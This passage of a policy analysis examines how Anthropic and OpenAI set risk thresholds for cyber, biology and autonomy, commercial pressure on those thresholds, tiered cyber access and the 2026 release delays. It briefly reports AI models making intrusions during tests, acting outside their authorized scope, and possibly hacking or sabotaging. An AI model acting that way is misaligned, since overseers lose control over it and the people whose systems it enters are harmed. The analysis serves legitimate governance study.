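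Koessler and colleagues agree that larger benefits can justify a less strict limit, but they think regulators and companies should weigh those benefits when setting the limit. A developer that waits to weigh them until a model has crossed a threshold can nearly always find some benefit to cite. Benefits are also difficult to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators use company revenue to estimate benefits when comparing them with risks. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the defensive value, since repairs to free software protect people who pay nothing.

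The best evidence of that value comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. It gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for cyber work. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws are rated critical or high severity. After the first month, Anthropic reported that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

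Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times larger than its partners' figures show, because only some partners answered the survey behind them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the number of survey reports as 33 and adds that partners classified their findings differently. The multiplier is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has an interest in making it high.

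A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and the record on fixing flaws is much weaker than the record on finding them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), an Italian news report, counts just over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws found. That is a minimum, because fewer than half the partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, is harsher. In November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 genuine flaws were awaiting action from the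 software's maintainers. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

Drew Todd of SecureWorld warns in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the dashboard and the partner survey are different datasets, so the low fix rate may not apply to the partners. Large companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Todd also cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 435 of the 33,000 serious flaws. Fixing those could still be very valuable, since one flaw in common software may expose millions of people, but the figure of 33,000 greatly overstates the harm prevented.

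### A later trigger or selective access

Even a large defensive benefit isn't enough to determine when safeguards should begin, because a later trigger gives the same skill to defenders and attackers. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model to everyone would prevent 80 expected deaths a year through better defence and cause 100 through attacks. Giving it only to vetted defenders might prevent 60 and cause 5. Selective access would then prevent a net 55 deaths a year, while general release would cause a net 20.

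Anthropic chose selective access through Project Glasswing, which *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, calls a "differential access program". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a wider release needed safeguards that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older scheme for security professionals. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the models open to everyone block most cyber work and that the company offers three levels of wider access.

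To test the levels, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multistage attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results for the first three rows below.

| Access | Who can apply | Work allowed | Attempts blocked, of 50 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
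| General | Anyone | Code review, finding and patching flaws in one's own code | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks on ordinary systems | 0 | 34 |
| Specialized | A few organizations, reviewed with the US government | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems and the like | No figure | 67.6% success rate without safeguards |

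At the Red Team level, the model did as well as it does with no safeguards, so on tasks like these almost all the protection comes from choosing and monitoring members. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, are still blocked. A criminal who took over a member's account could do a lot of damage, so the membership rules matter. A later edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) caps the Red Team level at 75 users per organization and the Specialized level at 25, and requires phishing-resistant logins, background checks and company-controlled devices. It also says that members may still find legitimate work blocked.

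The main drawback of selective access is that it excludes some defenders. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds for refusal that include doubts about an applicant's identity, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that someone compels access. Anthropic could refuse a hospital on the last ground because of the country it is in, even though the hospital faces the same criminals as everyone else. A later trigger would help that hospital, but it would also help the criminals. It would be better overall only if defenders who can't pass vetting accounted for much of the total benefit, and nothing in the Glasswing figures suggests that they do.

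The case for a later trigger is weaker for biology than for cyber. Knowledge of a virus also helps people develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, but biological defenses can take much longer to deploy than software fixes. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines within days, and the patch permanently removes that flaw. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and the immunity they provide wanes. Knowledge that makes a pathogen easier to build could therefore cause harm long before it helps protect anyone.

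Selective access suits biology at least as well as cyber, because most people who need to work with dangerous pathogens belong to laboratories that a developer can verify. The benefits may also be large outside defence, such as new cancer drugs. No one has produced a count like Glasswing's for biology, so a developer that cites defensive value there is relying on judgement.

### Consent and unequal exposure

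People often accept higher risks when they have chosen them and benefit from them. British limits allow workers ten times the yearly risk of death allowed for members of the public. Most victims of a pandemic or a loss of control would never have agreed to the risk, and many would have gained little from AI. A developer should therefore set stricter thresholds where the people at risk have neither consented nor benefited.

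Risks to people who haven't consented to them warrant stricter limits, but this gives little reason to set different thresholds for CBRN, cyber and autonomy. Cyberattacks also harm people who never accepted the risk, such as patients in a hospital hit by ransomware. Lack of consent is a reason to make all three thresholds stricter than the limits for risks that affect only a model's users, such as bad advice.

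How much risk each person bears matters, as well as how many deaths are expected in total. If 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, one of them is expected to die each year. The same is true of a million people who each face a 1 in a million risk. But according to TU Delft, a lifetime at the higher risk shortens a person's life expectancy by about three years, while a lifetime at the lower risk shortens it by about a day. A regulator that looks only at expected deaths will treat the two cases as equal.

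*Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) sets out alternatives to minimizing expected deaths, and distinguishes evaluations made before anyone knows who will die from evaluations of the final outcome. Both cases above result in one death a year on average, so the unfairness shows up only in people's prospects beforehand. Regulators sometimes act on such concerns. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

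For AI, this could favour a stricter threshold for cyber attacks, whose worst effects may fall on patients of small hospitals that can't afford a security team. A pandemic would threaten nearly everyone, although people in poor countries might wait longest for a vaccine.

### Where the arguments conflict

| Argument | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Stricter, most of all for published weights | Stricter for published weights; otherwise little effect | Much stricter where people could lose the ability to correct AI systems |
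| Aversion to very large accidents | Stricter | Little effect, except for attacks that could cripple a country | Much stricter |
| Deep uncertainty | Somewhat stricter | Little effect for common crime; stricter for attacks on infrastructure | Much stricter, until research narrows the range |
| Defensive benefits | Selective access; weak case for a later trigger | Selective access; somewhat better case for a later trigger | Selective access for research on safety and monitoring |
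| Consent | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Unequal exposure | Stricter if some countries get vaccines late | Stricter for harm to hospitals and small organizations | Unclear |

The benefits of cyber capabilities are a reason for a looser threshold, but some defenders are more exposed to attack than others, which is a reason for a stricter one. Selective access eases this conflict if the most exposed defenders get it. Todd reports that regional hospitals can apply for the Defense level, though a hospital still needs someone to act on what the model finds.

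The conflict in autonomy is harder to resolve. Deep uncertainty is a reason to stop early, but stopping early could prolong that uncertainty, because researchers may need to study capable models to reduce it. A better response is to restrict how a developer uses such a model while letting researchers test it in isolation, as long as the isolation holds.

Several of the arguments also rest on the same facts. A pandemic could kill a very large number of people, its probability is uncertain, and nobody could recall the pathogen. A developer that tightened the biological threshold tenfold for each of these reasons would make it a thousand times stricter, although it may have meant to add only a modest margin.

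### What would make an inequality deliberate

A difference in stringency counts as deliberate only if outsiders can see how large it is and why the developer chose it. The developer would have to publish the expected harm that each threshold allows, in a common unit and over a common period, though a broad range such as 10 to 100 deaths a year would be enough. It would also have to put a number on each reason for departing from equal stringency and list what the harm estimate already includes, so that readers can check for double counting.

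In an entry, the developer might write that the biological threshold allows one-fifth as much expected harm as the cyber threshold, based on a factor of 2 for errors that nobody could correct multiplied by a factor of 2.5 for aversion to accidents with more than a million deaths. The developer should publish the entry before testing the model, along with the next review date and the evidence that would change the numbers. It should also name the groups most exposed to the risk and explain whether it consulted them.

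The Dutch nuclear rule meets the most important of these conditions, because anyone can calculate from the formula how much stricter it is about large accidents. AI developers' frameworks don't, because they don't assign a probability to any size of harm. Anthropic's access levels are clearly deliberate, and the company has published how they perform. But its framework has no cyber threshold, so readers can't tell what capability would require these restrictions or how much harm Anthropic would accept without them. They also can't tell whether a lenient cyber rule reflects the skill's value to defenders or to the company.

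## Commercial value and lenient thresholds

A developer loses little revenue if its model refuses to help design pathogens, but far more if the model stops writing code, testing networks or doing research. The commercial-pressure hypothesis is that developers therefore set higher thresholds near the capabilities that earn money, raise those thresholds as models approach them, or attach weaker safeguards to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Past revisions give the hypothesis some support, mainly in automated research. But developers have also loosened thresholds for dangerous capabilities that earn them almost nothing, and in 2026 they held back some of their most valuable models.

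### Revenue is not benefit

A capability's benefit to society is a legitimate reason for a more lenient threshold, but the revenue it brings the developer is not.

A developer that considered only its own interests would restrict a capability when

*s* × *H* > *R*

Here *H* is the expected annual harm in dollars, *s* is the share of it that falls on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers, and *R* is the revenue the developer would lose by restricting. A regulator acting for everyone would restrict when *H* > *B*, where *B* is the benefit society would lose.

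In an invented example, the developer bears a tenth of the harm. Restricting weapons biology costs it $2 million in revenue and costs society $20 million in lost research, so the developer and the regulator would both restrict it at $20 million of expected harm. Restricting hacking skills costs the developer $500 million and society $1 billion, so the regulator would restrict them at $1 billion of expected harm and the developer at $5 billion. The developer's cyber threshold is therefore 250 times its biological one. The regulator's is 50 times higher, which is justified because restricting hacking skills costs society 50 times as much, so only the remaining factor of five comes from commercial interest.

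If the hypothesis is right, capabilities that sell well should have high thresholds or none at all. Revisions to those thresholds should mostly loosen them, and should come shortly before a model would otherwise cross them.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic publishes a changelog, so its revisions are the easiest to check. The effects in the third column are judgements about the wording.

| Date | Change | Likely effect | Anthropic's reason |
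|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for automated research; turns the self-replication threshold into a prompt for more testing | Stricter on research, looser on replication | Fast research could outpace safety testing; replication at that level didn't need stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; adds one for state weapons programmes | Stricter on weapons | To clarify which capabilities need more than the existing safeguards |
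| February 2026 | Drops the lower research threshold | Looser | Only general reasons: preset levels proved ambiguous, and no company can meet the highest standards alone |
| April 2026 | Defines doubling as the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Probably looser than the other reading | Clarity |
| May 2026 | Changes the new-weapons test from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Looser | To track the danger of concern better |
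| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays steady | Looser than the other reading | The threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself |

The February change fits the hypothesis best. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

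Crossing the threshold would have required little more of Anthropic, however. The main new duty was a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, and it had published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as that statement. The change to the safeguards was more valuable. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to commit to security against theft by states at later capability levels, but in February it turned this commitment into a recommendation to the industry.

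The July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in that report that Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic would therefore probably have judged the threshold unmet under any of the readings. The April and July revisions may still matter a great deal later, because they remove ways a model could cross the threshold.

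All three changes to the research threshold in 2026 made it more lenient. This is weak evidence, because three independent changes would all go that way one time in eight if loosening and tightening were equally likely, and these changes weren't independent.

The revision to the weapons threshold is the one that most plausibly changed a result. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that advanced biology is also valuable, since drug companies pay for it, and The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year. But if advanced biology counts as a valuable capability, then almost every capability does, and the hypothesis no longer predicts a difference between domains.

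The safeguards against known biological weapons changed in a similar way. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people the standard had to stop. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly change it. The argument is sensible, but the timing is as awkward as that of the February change, and this domain brings in little revenue.

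Cyber is different because Anthropic has never had a cyber threshold to revise. Its changelog, which goes back to 2023, records none. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that cyber still has no rating of its own, although it drove changes in the document. Zvi understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice. The hypothesis predicts this gap, but Anthropic's customers still aren't free to hack, because the company uses tiered access.

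Some changes were stricter. In February 2026 Anthropic added its threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems and began reporting on models it uses only internally. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cyber, CBRN and autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasive writing is useful to any business that advertises, and a threshold for it could have restricted an ordinary chatbot. The removal therefore fits the hypothesis that companies set more lenient thresholds for commercially valuable capabilities, though OpenAI's alternatives do place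 some limits on persuasion.

In 2026 OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation, listing it among the risks in its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework is still a separate document, and OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The company covers manipulation where it has to satisfy regulators, but it still used its April 2025 thresholds for Astra in September 2026.

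### Clauses tied to competitors

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals don't have them. OpenAI's does, subject to conditions about overall risk and public notice. Anthropic's clause was very narrow at first. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, the policy allowed them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

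The clause was in a footnote, and few readers seem to have given it much weight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more if its rivals are demonstrably safe or it has a clear lead. Changing the starting point can lead to the opposite result. Suppose three developers are each willing to use strong safeguards as long as the other two do. If they all start with strong safeguards, none has a reason to change, but if they all start with weak ones, each waits for the others. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so one secretive company is enough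 to keep its promise from taking effect.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint does little good unless the others join. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that some standards may be out of reach for any company alone, and cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". It also admits in the policy that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which rivals race ahead while it pauses.

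Zvi answers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund object that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted the cooperation that Anthropic says is missing. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. On balance they came to support the new policy, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred candour to a promise it wouldn't keep.

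The collective action argument is sound where a rival would quickly sell the same capability, which is truer of coding and research than of help with pathogens. A clause that treats all domains alike will therefore loosen safeguards most where competition is strongest, even if nobody intends that. Anthropic's firmest unconditional commitment is to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it achieved "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The marginal-cost standard would also favour low-cost safeguards, but it would count costs to everyone, whereas Anthropic's phrase refers to costs to the company.

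### The delays of 2026

The best evidence against the hypothesis is that developers gave up revenue and research time in the domains where it says they wouldn't.

| Month | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra without tighter controls | Tests that could not rule out the Critical cyber threshold |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra |
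| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' intrusions during tests |
| September | OpenAI: Astra's full cyber functions, except for vetted users | The Critical rating |
| September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic: the release and full internal use of its newest model, for at least six weeks | Safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |

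Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a capability threshold. Anthropic's August post on new safety measures opened with the intrusions themselves. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and described a behavioural fault, for which OpenAI has no threshold. The cyber threshold may still have contributed, because a model rated High or above in cyber needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

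Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its delay in November can't have followed from one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei gave two reasons for the delay: without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. He added that the filters against misuse had not reached the standard that more capable models require, and that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

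The announcement also came after a summer of incidents at several companies and less than a month after midterm elections marked by a voter backlash against AI. Amodei wanted other developers to join calls for a larger halt. These could all have contributed to the decision, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each did.

In the formula above, incidents and public anger raise *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the developer, so even a company that cared only about profit might have delayed. Delaying also had a limited cost. If the new model would have raised yearly revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would have cost about 1.2% of a year's revenue, while a permanent restriction would cost 10% every year.

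Even so, revenue alone doesn't easily explain the November decision, because Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. Anthropic gave up less in an earlier decision. Axios reported in August that the company had no plans to release its internal Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly, so it gave up sales but could still use the model for research. Zvi's possible reasons for keeping Model 2 in-house include danger, the risk of speeding up rivals, and a design suited only to internal work.

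These delays show that a company with lenient or missing thresholds can still act cautiously. Zvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions. But the hypothesis is about the rules, and a company can end voluntary caution without breaking any rule.

### Other explanations

Lenient thresholds near valuable capabilities could have other explanations. The dangers may be harder to measure, the skills may help defenders, or the risk models may be too new to have settled. The ratings of revenue and testing below are rough judgements.

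| Danger | Revenue at stake | Testing | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Low | Moderately hard | Anthropic and OpenAI apply safeguards as a precaution |
| New biological weapons | Uncertain | Hard | Anthropic narrowed its threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Low | Hard | Anthropic removed them; OpenAI has no threshold |
| Cyber | High | Easier | OpenAI has two thresholds and has acted on both; Anthropic has none |
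| Automated research | High | Hard | Anthropic narrowed its threshold; OpenAI kept both of its own |
| Persuasion | Moderate | Moderately hard | OpenAI removed it |

Difficulty of measurement can explain the missing nuclear thresholds, but revenue can't. At Anthropic, revenue can explain the missing cyber threshold, while difficulty of measurement can't, because a successful break-in is about as clear a test result as the field has. Defensive value might justify a lenient cyber threshold, but not the absence of one, and it has little to do with automated research. Some risk models are also new, and Anthropic says its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible given that the threshold was reworded three times in five months. But if honest confusion were the cause, some revisions should have been stricter.

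The loosened thresholds are alike more in the trouble that crossing them would cause than in the revenue from their domains. GovAI reported that Anthropic gave this as a reason for its rewrite. The pressure to avoid that trouble applies to weapons as well as to code. Commercial value probably adds to it, because a pause costs more when the model sells well, but six domains and two companies are too few to show by how much.

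Better evidence could separate the explanations. If measurement is the obstacle, a developer would tighten its threshold when a good test appears. If defensive value is the reason, it would give access to volunteers who maintain free software as readily as to large customers. An outside reviewer could also check whether staff drafted threshold revisions before or after they saw the test results of the models affected. If they usually drafted them afterwards, and mostly for products that sell, the commercial hypothesis would be much stronger.

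### Remedies

The simplest protection is to fix the tolerance and the triggering score before testing a model. Zvi accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much stronger justification when a model is about to cross the threshold. A developer could apply stricter thresholds immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change. For this commitment to be worth something, the developer would sometimes have to honour a mistaken threshold for several months, as Anthropic would have with its first one for self-replication.

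Published reasons for changing a threshold help if they are specific. Anthropic's changelog is useful, but the reason it gives, "to better track the threat model of concern", doesn't show whether any existing model met the old wording. A developer should assess its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results.

Outside review is weakest where the hypothesis predicts the most trouble. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has heavily redacted its report. Narrowing that threshold therefore also postpones the review in which outsiders might object to the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review sooner, but as of August it had not done so. A voluntary review has already proved useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low in February,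 but found that the company's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

Executives still make the final decision. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion of the 2024 edition, one commenter objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy. Another replied that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advice of its safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. In November Anthropic gave outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-like access to its models, which should make it harder to hide an inconvenient test result, but the evaluators can't block a release.

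Regulators could set the level for everyone, which would remove the excuse that rivals are less careful. Anthropic's policy says third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to implement its recommendations. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The law would first use a training compute threshold and might add a capability threshold later. In November, Amodei discussed how the government could slow development, either by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking new models until their safeguards are ready. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and he suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

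Under a common rule, developers would still have commercial reasons to lobby for lenient limits on coding and research. A regulator could guard against this by publishing its risk tolerance and risk estimates for each domain before companies comment on where to set the thresholds.
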